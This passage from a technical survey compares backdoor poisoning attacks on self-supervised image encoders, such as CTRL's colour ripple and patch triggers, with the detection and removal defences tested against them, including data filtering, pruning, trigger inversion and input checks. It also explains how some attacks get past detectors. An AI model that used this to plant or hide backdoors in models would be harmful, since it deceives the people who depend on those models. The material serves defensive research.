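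They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using only target-class images with their correct labels. The triggers were CTRL's faint colour ripple (the frequency trigger) and a randomly placed patch. They chose training lengths that gave the supervised networks and the encoders similar clean accuracy. The ripple's ASR with SimCLR was the 98.3% mentioned earlier, while neither of the matched supervised attacks exceeded 67%. So if the ripple is easier to detect in supervised networks, a stronger backdoor isn't the reason.

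### Two side effects that mostly disappear

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images, sometimes to almost zero within the first few passes through the data. Recognising one repeated pattern is easier than learning what trucks look like. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored SimCLR encoder on a small labelled dataset that contained more poisoned images. The loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster. The trigger was the same, so the difference seems to come from the training task.

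The second side effect is that the features of poisoned and clean trucks overlapped in the contrastive encoders, which a version of the entanglement ratio confirmed. In the supervised network, poisoned trucks again formed a cluster well away from clean ones.

A supervised network can classify a poisoned image by its trigger alone and learn about trucks from the clean images. A contrastive attack needs both the truck and the trigger, because the truck places the image among other trucks and the trigger connects it to other triggered images. This fits the earlier finding that the attack fails when the ripple is too strong. The same happened with patches. With SimCLR, the attack success rate was 57.0% for a patch 5 pixels wide but 0.1% for one 10 pixels wide.

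The two kinds of feature also develop together inside the encoder. When Li and colleagues built a classifier on an early stage of a SimCLR encoder, its clean accuracy was 64.5% and its ASR was 15.2%. Both rose at each later stage they tested, reaching 83.1% and 86.4% at the last.

### Defences that rely on these side effects

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aims to train a clean model on poisoned data. The method isolates the images whose loss falls fastest, then trains the model to unlearn them. The table gives the percentage of all poisoned images that the method isolated.

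| Share of training images isolated | Ripple, supervised | Ripple, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

The contrastive loss gives some information about which images are poisoned. Isolating 5% of the images at random would find about 5% of the poison, and the method found 39.6% of the ripple images. But only about 200 of the 2,500 isolated images were poisoned, and another 300 poisoned images stayed in the training set.

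Three other defences rely on poisoned images having distinctive features:

- **Activation clustering** splits the features of each class into two clusters. If a class splits cleanly, the smaller cluster is probably poison. This requires labels, so Li and colleagues supplied the true ones. Even then, the target class split less cleanly than some unpoisoned classes, and the defence didn't identify it. They give no supervised result for comparison.
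- **SCAn** treats each feature vector as a typical vector for its class plus some variation, and looks for a class that fits better as a mixture of two groups. With the false-positive rate (the share of clean images wrongly flagged) set to 0.5%, it found 63% of supervised ripple images and 28% of contrastive ones. Half of the images in this test were poisoned, a far larger share than in the training data.
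- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, since the backdoor may depend on them. Removing about 240 neurons reduced the supervised ASR to zero at an acceptable cost in accuracy. In the contrastive encoder, ASR and accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack meant removing almost every neuron.

Another defence, decoupling, uses self-supervised learning as protection. It trains the main part of the network without labels, so that false labels can't make the network group poisoned images together. It then trains a classifier and discards images that the classifier is unsure about. But CTRL attacks this label-free training, and the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones from the target class.

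### Defences that test the finished classifier

Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion, a search for a small input change that acts like a trigger. For each class, it finds the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images of all other classes to it. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the classifier probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse measures this difference with an anomaly index and flags the classifier if the index is above 2. For the ripple, the average index was 0.72 with contrastive training.

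STRIP blends each input with several other images and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. A clean frog blended with other pictures should produce high entropy, while a triggered frog should still be classified as "truck" as long as the trigger survives blending. STRIP therefore flags inputs with low entropy. On the contrastive ripple, it caught 1.1% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%, about as many as random flagging would catch.

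### Is it the training or the trigger?

Li and colleagues conclude that the intertwining of trigger and target-class features makes these defences ineffective, whatever the trigger. Their own results only partly support this:

| Defence and measure | Ripple, supervised | Ripple, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn, poison found at 0.5% false positives | 63.0% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 28.4% |
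| SCAn, poison found at 2% false positives | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, anomaly index (alarm above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| STRIP, triggered inputs found at 2% false positives | not reported | 2.0% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

SCAn found most of the patch triggers used against contrastive learning once the defender accepted 2% false positives, and it found more of these than of the ripple triggers used against supervised learning. In the earlier CTRL paper, Li and colleagues measured 97% for SCAn on patch triggers in supervised learning, so SCAn's results also depend on test details that neither paper explains.

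Neural Cleanse also missed the supervised ripple, which is unsurprising because its search favours changes to a small area and a ripple covers the whole image. Only the patch results clearly show that the type of training affects this defence.

For STRIP, false labels matter more than the type of training. In supervised learning, it detected 5.9% of patch triggers when the poisoned images had correct labels and 59.8% when they had false ones. With false labels, the network must learn to follow the trigger over everything else in the picture, which probably helps the trigger survive STRIP's blending. Attackers who poison unlabelled data have no labels to falsify, so STRIP might miss their triggers even if trigger and target-class features didn't overlap.

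The training method makes the clearest difference to *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. With both triggers, when the defence isolated 1% of the training data, it found over 90% of the poisoned samples under supervised learning but almost none under contrastive learning.

An independent test also gave mixed results. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adapted several supervised detectors to unlabelled data. The table shows how much of the poisoned data three of them found on CIFAR-10. Beatrix is the detector of unusual features that DRUPE evaded.

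| Detector | Patch with false labels, supervised | WaNet, supervised | ISSBA, supervised | CTRL, SimCLR | Saha and colleagues' patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 90.5% | 8.3% | 11.0% | 36.8% | 9.9% |
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 85.4% | 28.1% | 55.2% | 20.2% | 6.2% |
| Beatrix | 93.8% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 2.8% |

The poisoning rates differ between columns, so small differences in the results mean little. But activation clustering already fails on WaNet and ISSBA in supervised learning, where it also flags about 40% of clean images. Some of the apparent weakness against contrastive backdoors is therefore a weakness against faint triggers in general.

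Beatrix detected as much of CTRL's poison as of ISSBA's, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered CTRL's ASR from 81.4% to 16.8%. So some feature-based detectors still work when poisoned and clean features overlap. Beatrix measures how an image's features vary together, which may reveal a trigger even when the image lies among clean trucks. All three detectors did badly on the last patch, but Pan and colleagues point out that this attack barely worked, which left little to detect.

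### Why STRIP fails on encoders, and STRIP-Cl

In the GhostEncoder paper (2023), Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for STRIP's failure. They found that blending hardly disturbs clean images when the classifier uses a good encoder, because the encoder still extracts the original picture's features. Clean inputs then have low entropy too, so no threshold separates them from triggered ones. Li and colleagues argue that triggered and clean images respond similarly to blending because their features are similar. Neither group tested its explanation separately.

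Wang and colleagues also suggest that training without labels blurs the boundaries between classes and so lowers entropy. This is harder to follow, since a classifier with blurry boundaries should usually be less certain, which means higher entropy.

Wang and colleagues' replacement, STRIP-Cl, ignores the probabilities and counts only the predicted classes. If it blends each input with 100 clean images, a clean frog might be labelled "frog" 60 times and something else 40 times, while a frog with a white square might be labelled "truck" 98 times. STRIP-Cl flags inputs whose most common label has an unusually high count. They also changed the blending weights, so counting may not explain all of the improvement.

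They tested it on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with these ASRs before and after filtering:

| Downstream task | BadEncoder, before | BadEncoder, after | GhostEncoder, before | GhostEncoder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 15.8% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% | 14.5% | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| SVHN | 99.1% | 3.2% | 24.4% | 24.1% |

STRIP-Cl also separated clean inputs from inputs with Saha and colleagues' patch, after Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 5% to strengthen that attack. The original STRIP failed on both patch attacks where STRIP-Cl succeeded, so blending can still expose a backdoored encoder's trigger if the defender uses the right measurement. However, the paper gives no false-positive rates, which a user would need before relying on the filter.

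It fails against GhostEncoder because blending in another picture can easily disrupt faint, image-specific noise, while a white square remains a white square.

### Filtering by density

Li and colleagues noticed that triggered images lie unusually close together in a contrastive encoder's feature space. They can overlap with the truck images and still be more tightly packed. A defender can therefore train an encoder, remove the densest clusters of training images, and train again on the rest.

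A test of this on CTRL's poison, with SimCLR and CIFAR-10, used DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that requires the defender to choose how many images make a cluster. The numbers of missed images below are calculated from the detection rates.

| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size | Poison found | Clean images removed | Poisoned images missed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
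| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 59.8% |

With the smaller cluster size, the defence nearly stops the attack, but at 1% poisoning it discards about 5,000 clean images to remove 483 poisoned ones. With the larger size, it spares the clean images but leaves a working backdoor. In the last row, the 55 poisoned images it missed out of 2,500 were enough for an ASR of 59.8%, so even a very high detection rate may not stop the attack.

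Another clustering method, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate without removing any clean ones. It took an hour and a half, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds. That is practical for 50,000 images, but might not be for a web-scale dataset.

### Pruning without data

Pruning can also work if the defender chooses what to remove from the weights instead of from the activity on clean images. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning calculates, for each channel of a layer, an upper limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. Channels that respond strongly to a trigger tend to have high limits. The defence removes a channel if its limit exceeds

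$$\mu + u\,\sigma$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the limits in that layer, and *u* controls how many channels it removes. A smaller *u* removes more.

Any *u* between 1.8 and 6.5 worked well against the supervised ripple, but only values between 2.2 and 3.0 did against the contrastive one. Li and colleagues propose lowering *u* until accuracy starts to drop sharply. This gave *u* = 2.4, with an ASR of 14.3% and an accuracy of 80.4%. Finding that point requires labelled test images, so the full procedure is not really data-free.

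Pruning can also make up for poor filtering. Pruning the retrained encoder from the second row of the table above reduced its ASR from 43.8% to 12.6%, with an accuracy of 79.6%.

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues had tested a simpler defence, adding random noise to the training images. CTRL withstood noise of up to 16 out of 255 brightness levels. Noise of 25 levels reduced the ASR to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise is enough.

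### A retest in 2026

In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that poisoned images cluster densely, but they got weaker results from defences that rely on this clustering. They attacked SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL with CTRL and filtered the images with DBSCAN. The ranges cover all three methods.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR after filtering and retraining | ASR after filtering, retraining and pruning |
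|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–99% | 47–52% | 13–28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96% | 63–75% | 30–35% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49–67% | 37–49% | 19–28% |

On CIFAR-10, filtering alone did about as well as Li and colleagues' less successful setting at 1% poisoning, and the combination came close to their result with SimCLR. On the two 100-class datasets, where chance is about 1%, even the combination left a usable backdoor. Zhu and colleagues were comparing these defences with their own, so they may have tuned the competing defences less carefully. These figures also don't cover the slower OPTICS method.

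## Can whoever trains the encoder find or neutralise the poisoned images?

A trainer who has collected a large unlabelled dataset can examine every image, train trial encoders on it, and change how the final encoder learns. But a few hundred poisoned images may be hidden among a hundred thousand clean ones, with no labels to show which are out of place. Some defences try to find and remove the poison, and others change the training so that the poison has no effect.

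### PatchSearch: testing which patches move other images

A successful trigger has an effect that a trainer can test for. Pasted on unrelated images, it makes the encoder give them all similar features. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use this effect to find the poison. Their method, PatchSearch, works as follows:

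1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. Poisoned images tend to end up together.
2. For a given image, find the small square that does most to place it in its cluster. Grad-CAM, a standard tool for showing which parts of an image drive a network's output, locates the square.
3. Paste that square on 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster. A piece of an ordinary truck moves few of them, but a trigger moves many.
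4. Score two random images per cluster, drop the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and repeat until none are left.
5. Train a classifier to recognise images that contain the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images. Remove every image it flags and train the final encoder on the rest.

Step 4 scores about 8,000 images in all, or 6% of ImageNet-100, with 2,000 in the first round and 1,500 in the second. Each image needs 1,000 pasted copies, so the scoring takes about 8 million passes through the encoder. The trainer also has to train an extra encoder just for the search.

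Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on Saha and colleagues' patch attack. These are averages over ten target classes on ImageNet-100:

| Encoder | Poisoning rate | Poison found | Share of removed images that were poisoned | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 42.0%, 0.7% | 66.5%, 66.4% |
| Vision transformer, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5%, 0.8% | 70.6%, 70.2% |
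| Vision transformer, MoCo v3 | 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2%, 1.5% | 70.7%, 70.1% |

PatchSearch needs no clean data. If the dataset isn't poisoned, the method removes about 5% of the images, which lowers accuracy only slightly.

The search depends on the trial encoder having learned the backdoor well. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, the attack had an ASR of 14.2%, which was high enough to do harm but too low for PatchSearch to detect. Tejankar and colleagues instead filtered the data with the more vulnerable vision transformer, then trained the ResNet-18 on what was left, which reduced its ASR to 0.8%. So it makes sense to search with an encoder that is easy to attack, even if the trainer plans to release a different one.

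### Where the patch search breaks down

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports much worse results from running the published PatchSearch code on the same attack and the same type of vision transformer. PatchSearch removed about 12,800 images instead of 1,570, and only 5.4% of the removed images were poisoned, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The average ASR was still low, at 4.8%, but ASR reached 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship".

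Their own method, PoisonCAM, replaces Grad-CAM. It blacks out random squares 256 times per image to locate those whose removal changes the image's cluster. PoisonCAM found 98.7% of the poison, 49.3% of the images it removed were poisoned, and the ASR fell to 0.7%. Tejankar and colleagues had reported almost identical figures for PatchSearch, so it's unclear whether PoisonCAM beats PatchSearch when PatchSearch works as they described.

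Both groups tested only visible patches, and Tejankar and colleagues say their method assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. An imperceptible trigger such as CTRL's colour ripple covers the whole image. Pasting a square from that image onto another picture would transfer only a small part of the ripple, so it would probably move few images. A trigger that BLTO fits to one image may not work on another.

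PatchSearch can miss even visible patches. When Chen, Gui and colleagues ran it on their Noisy Alignment attack with MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, about 30% of the dataset, and found 46.3% of the poisoned images. Deleting 30% of the dataset at random would have found about 30% of them. After retraining, the attack success rate was 61.0% with MoCo v2 and 77.1% with SimSiam, compared with 84.8% and 97.1% in the undefended tests. One possible reason is that half of each poisoned image is an ordinary picture of the target class, so the square that places the image in its cluster may show part of the target object, such as a dog, and not the trigger.

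### ASSET: training a detector to separate the two

ASSET (Pan et al., USENIX Security 2023) makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. It trains a separate network, the detector, to react differently to clean and poisoned images. The trainer needs about 1,000 images known to be clean, but no labels for them.

The detector *f* outputs *k* numbers for each image *x*, and the loss is their variance:

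$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

where *f̄*(*x*) is the average of the *k* numbers. With four outputs, (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a loss of 0 and (4, 0, 0, 0) gives a loss of 3. Training alternates between lowering this loss on the known clean images and raising it on the suspect data. For clean images in the suspect data, the two steps roughly cancel out, because those images resemble the known clean ones. Nothing lowers the loss on the poisoned images, so it should end up high.

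This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because the step that raises the loss then acts almost entirely on clean images. It also works poorly against backdoors that take many epochs to form, since by then the detector can memorise which images came from which set. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop. In each batch, a small network classifies images as suspect or known clean, using features from an encoder trained on the suspect data. The network is most confident about the poisoned images, so the method raises the loss only on the images it is most confident about.

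The trainer chooses a cut-off by fitting a bell curve to the lower half of the losses, then removes images whose losses are far above it. This assumes that at most half of the data is poisoned.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CTRL, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned:

| Training method | Poison found | Clean images removed | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
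| SimCLR | 97.4% | 0.69% | 81.4% | 2.5% | 85.3%, 85.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 98.2% | 0.32% | 56.3% | 3.7% | 86.5%, 87.9% |
| BYOL | 94.6% | 0.57% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 85.5%, 85.5% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the first attack success rate as 61.4%, which is probably a misprint. Encoders trained on clean data scored 1–2%, so filtering removed nearly all of the backdoor. With SimCLR, ASSET missed about 13 of 500 poisoned images and discarded about 340 clean ones. It also found over 90% of the poison from two patch attacks that barely worked, while none of the five other detectors tested found more than 10%.

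These are the best published results against an imperceptible trigger among the filters discussed here, but they depend on a clean set that is hard to obtain. Pan and colleagues took theirs from the test split of the same dataset. They suggest that a trainer could collect one by manual inspection or automatic screening, but people can't reliably spot a trigger designed to be invisible. At 1% poisoning, 1,000 images picked at random from the suspect data would include about ten poisoned ones. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue in *DEFUSE* that clean data from the same distribution is usually unavailable.

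Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist, because altered images never occur in clean data. Their argument doesn't show that ASSET can find that detector with 1,000 examples, or that an attacker can't interfere. In tests on supervised networks, they let an attacker who knew the detector and the clean set adjust the poison to look harmless. ASSET then found 36% to 98% of the poison, depending on the trigger, and one attack still had an ASR of 58.3%. When the attacker didn't know which network architectures the defender used, ASSET found at least 83%. They didn't run these tests on self-supervised encoders.

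Like PatchSearch, ASSET requires training one encoder on the suspect data and another on the filtered data. It also requires training the detector.

### Keeping the crops together

A trainer can also leave the poisoned images in the dataset and change the augmentations. The Noisy Alignment attack requires one crop to fall in the triggered half of a composite image and the other in the target-class half. Chen, Gui and colleagues, who developed the attack, also designed a defence that prevents the crops from falling this way.

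They required every crop to keep at least 80% of the image, instead of their usual minimum of 20%. The triggered picture and the target-class picture each fill half of the joined image, so a crop that large must show at least 60% of each. Because both views then contain most of both pictures, the encoder can match the views without connecting the trigger to the target class.

*CorruptEncoder* (2022) proposes a gentler change called localised cropping. The program takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region slightly, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two views then usually both contain the trigger, both contain the target object, or contain neither.

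The table shows both defences, with MoCo v2 as the training method. The two attacks used different downstream tasks, so accuracies can be compared only within the same attack.

| Attack | Change to training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Alignment | None | 82.3% | 66.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | Crops keep at least 80% | 0.5% | 42.9% |
| Noisy Alignment | No random crops | 0.9% | 36.1% |
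| CorruptEncoder | None | 89.9% | 61.2% |
| CorruptEncoder | Localised cropping | 0.9% | 56.3% |
| CorruptEncoder | ContrastiveCrop | 90.8% | 62.1% |

Large crops stop Noisy Alignment, which confirms how the attack works, but they lower accuracy by 23 points, which few trainers would accept. Localised cropping lowers accuracy by about 5 points. It should also work against Noisy Alignment, since two neighbouring crops rarely land in different halves of an image, but neither paper reports that test. ContrastiveCrop, an existing method of cropping around the main content of an image, failed because the region it chose contained both the trigger and the object.

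None of these changes requires clean data or a second round of training, but they only make sense against composite images. In Saha and colleagues' attack, the trigger sits on the target object and works best when both views contain it, so keeping the crops together might even help the attacker. The same goes for CTRL and BLTO, whose triggers appear in every crop.

### Mixing and blurring

Tejankar and colleagues also tried i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a random piece of another image into each training image. The encoder has to match the mixture to both sources, in proportion to the area each one fills. This lowered the ASR of the patch attack from 34.5% to 4.9% with MoCo v3 and from 42.0% to 7.4% with BYOL. Clean accuracy rose by 5 points with MoCo v3 and half a point with BYOL. Combining i-CutMix with PatchSearch lowered the ASR to 0.4–0.5%, about the same as for a clean encoder.

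In a test with one target class, pasting pieces of real pictures with i-CutMix lowered the ASR from 28.5% to 5.4%, while pasting black squares or random noise left it at 27–30%. Tejankar and colleagues think that the pieces of real pictures force the encoder to judge the whole image instead of relying on one small region. If they are right, i-CutMix may do little against a trigger spread over the whole image, but they tested only patch triggers.

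The easiest defence against CTRL's ripple is the Gaussian blur that standard ImageNet recipes already include. Blur weakens the attack, and in Chen, Gui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, encoders trained with it were also 2 to 3 points more accurate. It is not a general defence, however, because BLTO's trigger survives it.

### Distilling the encoder on trusted images

A trainer with plenty of trusted images can train a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on those images alone. The trigger never appears in them, so the new encoder has no chance to copy the response to it. Saha and colleagues proposed this defence for their own attack, and Tejankar and colleagues compared it with PatchSearch, using MoCo v2 and 1% poisoning:

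| Defence | Trusted images, as a share of the training set | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.0% | 50.1% |
| Distillation | 25% | 0.8% | 44.6% |
| Distillation | 10% | 0.9% | 38.3% |
| Distillation | 5% | 1.1% | 32.1% |
| PatchSearch | none | 1.0% | 49.4% |

Distillation also reduced the ASR to about 1% for CorruptEncoder and below 1% for Noisy Alignment, which PatchSearch didn't stop. It is therefore more dependable than PatchSearch against patches, but a trainer with that much trusted data may not need the suspect data at all. In principle, distillation should work regardless of what the trigger looks like, although the published tests used patches. BLTO would be an exception on CIFAR-10, where its trigger also fools clean encoders.

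### Filtering at web scale

The datasets in these tests hold between 50,000 and 127,000 images, and the methods may not carry over to hundreds of millions. The computation PatchSearch needs for scoring depends on the number of clusters, not the number of images, but a larger dataset may need more clusters. Suppose 40,000 of 400 million images are poisoned, and the trainer sorts them all into 1,000 clusters of equal size. Even if all the poisoned images landed in one cluster, they would make up only a tenth of it, and two images drawn at random from that cluster would both be clean 81% of the time. The trainer would need about 10,000 clusters for the poison to fill one, and would still have to train a very large encoder twice.

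*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) compares several data filters and warns that one based on a network's activations scales poorly to billions of images. It suggests instead scanning web-scraped collections before training with SPECTRE, a 2021 method that looks for statistical traces of poison in an encoder's features. But when Pan and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to unlabelled data, it found 0.4% of CTRL's poisoned images while removing 1.5% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting images at random.

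Some of the newest defences don't use the training data. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder's output for each input with those of trusted public encoders. *DEFUSE* also checks inputs to a finished encoder. A trainer could run such checks before releasing an encoder, but they detect triggered inputs without removing the backdoor.

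## Can the user of a downloaded encoder detect or remove a backdoor?

Someone who downloads an encoder has its weights and perhaps a few thousand images, but not the training data, and doesn't know which class an attacker might have chosen. The obvious check is to build a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that classifier with a backdoor detector made for supervised networks, such as Neural Cleanse.

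Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, scanned classifiers built on a backdoored encoder whose target was the digit "one". The anomaly index was 2.18 for a classifier of house numbers, just above the alarm level of 2, but only 1.23 for everyday objects and 1.49 for traffic signs. Scanning a classifier can therefore miss the backdoor if the task doesn't include the target class, and a user who then shares the encoder may pass the backdoor on to someone whose task does.

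### DECREE: a search for the smallest patch

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder itself. It relies on how tightly BadEncoder's triggered images cluster. Adding the white square raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

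$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} s\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99, \qquad x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *s* is cosine similarity, and *x*′ is one of *N* images *x* with the pattern *t* added. The mask *m* sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of these values. The paper prints the mask the other way round, but minimising ‖*m*‖₁ only makes sense in this form.

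DECREE then divides the size of the mask by the largest size an input can have, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A few pixels of the attacker's patch may be enough to give images of a frog, a truck and a ship similar embeddings in a backdoored encoder, while only a large pattern can do this in a clean one.

Feng and colleagues used DECREE to scan 444 encoders, including some trained on image-text pairs. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of the 111 clean ones. It also separated the two groups when it searched with images from a different dataset than the encoder's training data. But all the image-target backdoors in this test had an attack success rate of at least 99%, so they were easy cases.

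### Why DECREE misses CTRL

The threshold of 0.1 is reasonable for patches. Feng and colleagues tried squares covering 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, and the patterns DECREE recovered all scored below 0.05, because an encoder learns only part of its trigger. They argue that nobody would use a much larger trigger, since people would see it. That argument doesn't apply to a faint ripple, which can cover the whole image without attracting attention.

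CTRL's ripple scored about 0.23, so DECREE missed it. Feng and colleagues say this is because DECREE was built for patches. But its mask can take small values everywhere, so in principle its search could also find a faint change to the whole image.

The requirement of 0.99 similarity may matter as much as the size of the mask. BadEncoder pulls every triggered image to the same point, but a poisoning attack only has to move them among the target-class images, which may differ a lot from one another. DRUPE shows that spreading the triggered images out can be enough to escape detection, since DECREE missed it even though its trigger is a visible patch. Saha and colleagues' patch attack also escaped, with a score of 0.23, though its ASR was below 10% in this test. CorruptEncoder, whose patch works much better, scored 0.08, just low enough for an alarm.

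Feng and colleagues also tried WaNet's warp and ISSBA's hidden noise as triggers in BadEncoder, two years before the CVPR 2025 tests described earlier. The ASRs were 10.2% and 10.0% on a ten-class task, which is about chance, so DECREE had no working backdoor to find.

### SSL-Cleanse: a search for faint triggers too

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to triggers that cover the whole image. It first clusters unlabelled images by their features. The clusters stand in for the unknown classes, so the number of clusters should be close to the number of classes. An existing method of choosing this number found 20 clusters in ImageNet-100. Averaging that method's scores over neighbouring candidate numbers gave 100, the true number of classes, and raised detection accuracy by 30 percentage points.

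For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse then looks for two patterns that make images from other clusters resemble images in that cluster:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{size}} = -s\big(f(x),f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{loss}_{\text{strength}} = -s\big(f(x),f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\,t\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is an image in the cluster, *x*′ is an image from another cluster with the pattern added, and *λ* sets how much the search penalises a large or strong pattern. The size penalty suits patches, and the strength penalty suits faint ripples like CTRL's.

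An unusually small or weak pattern suggests a backdoor. SSL-Cleanse computes an index for each pattern by taking the distance of its size from the median size and dividing by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If the median size is 100 and the median distance is 10, a pattern of size 60 has an index of 40/14.8 ≈ 2.7. SSL-Cleanse flags an index above 2.

Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders trained with BYOL, SimCLR and MoCo v2, half of them backdoored:

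| Dataset | Attack | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Saha and colleagues' patch | 99 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 112 of 150 | 14 of 150 |
| ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues' patch | 108 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 131 of 150 | 24 of 150 |

SSL-Cleanse found 75% of the backdoors, including most of CTRL's, but also flagged 12% of the clean encoders. False alarms were more common on ImageNet-100, perhaps because having more clusters makes it more likely that one stands out by chance. If one in 100 published encoders had a backdoor, about 94% of the alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine an encoder more closely, and because SSL-Cleanse missed a quarter of the backdoors, a pass doesn't show that an encoder is safe.

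### Checking inputs with Beatrix and DeDe

A user can also check each input as it arrives, without changing the encoder. Beatrix (2023) compares an input's Gram matrix, which records the products of pairs of features, with the Gram matrices of clean images.

In the June 2026 Platonic Defense paper by Chen, Dong and colleagues, Beatrix averaged an AUC of 0.97 across seven attacks. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Beatrix scored 0.89 on BLTO and 1.00 on both CTRL and DRUPE, although DRUPE's designers had found Beatrix barely better than guessing against their attack. The two groups used different encoders, which may explain the difference.

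DeDe, described earlier, flags inputs that its decoder rebuilds badly from the feature vector and a few patches of the image. Hou and colleagues hide 90% of each image during training and 99% when checking inputs, so the rebuilt image depends mostly on the feature vector. They recommend flagging any input whose reconstruction error is more than 1.5 times the average training error.

On small images, DeDe flagged 97.6% of triggered inputs for DRUPE, 93.1% for BadEncoder and 87.2% for CTRL, with false-alarm rates of 2.4%, 6.9% and 12.8% respectively. Each false-alarm rate equals the share of triggered inputs missed, which suggests that the threshold was chosen to balance the two errors. A user without triggered examples couldn't find that threshold, and the 1.5 rule might do better or worse.

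Hou and colleagues also changed their method for CTRL by hiding only 75% of each image during training and adding random feature vectors to cover regions that clean images don't reach. A user who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know to make these changes, so the CTRL result is probably optimistic. But the decoder worked almost as well on CTRL when it was trained on a different dataset from the encoder's.

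### DEFUSE: redrawing the picture from its features

*DEFUSE* (August 2026), by Chen, Gui and colleagues, also rebuilds images but uses no patches of the original. They argue that DeDe's patches give the decoder so much information that it can ignore the feature vector. In their test on small pictures of traffic signs, shrinking BadEncoder's trigger patch to four pixels wide reduced DeDe's AUC to 0.82, while the ASR was still 96%.

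A feature vector alone doesn't contain enough detail to restore every pixel, so DEFUSE tries only to restore what the picture shows. It starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates images from text. A small layer turns the suspect encoder's feature vector into four tokens that take the place of the text, and fine-tuning teaches the generator to draw a matching picture. The score is

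$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\;\phi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

where *f* is the suspect encoder, *g* is the generator, and *φ* is DINOv2, a public encoder that the user trusts. If the input shows a frog but the generator draws a truck, the two pictures have different DINOv2 features, and a low score sets off the alarm. Comparing pixels works less well because two pictures of similar frogs can differ in almost every pixel. For CTRL, the AUC was 0.90 with DINOv2 features and 0.61 with pixel distances.

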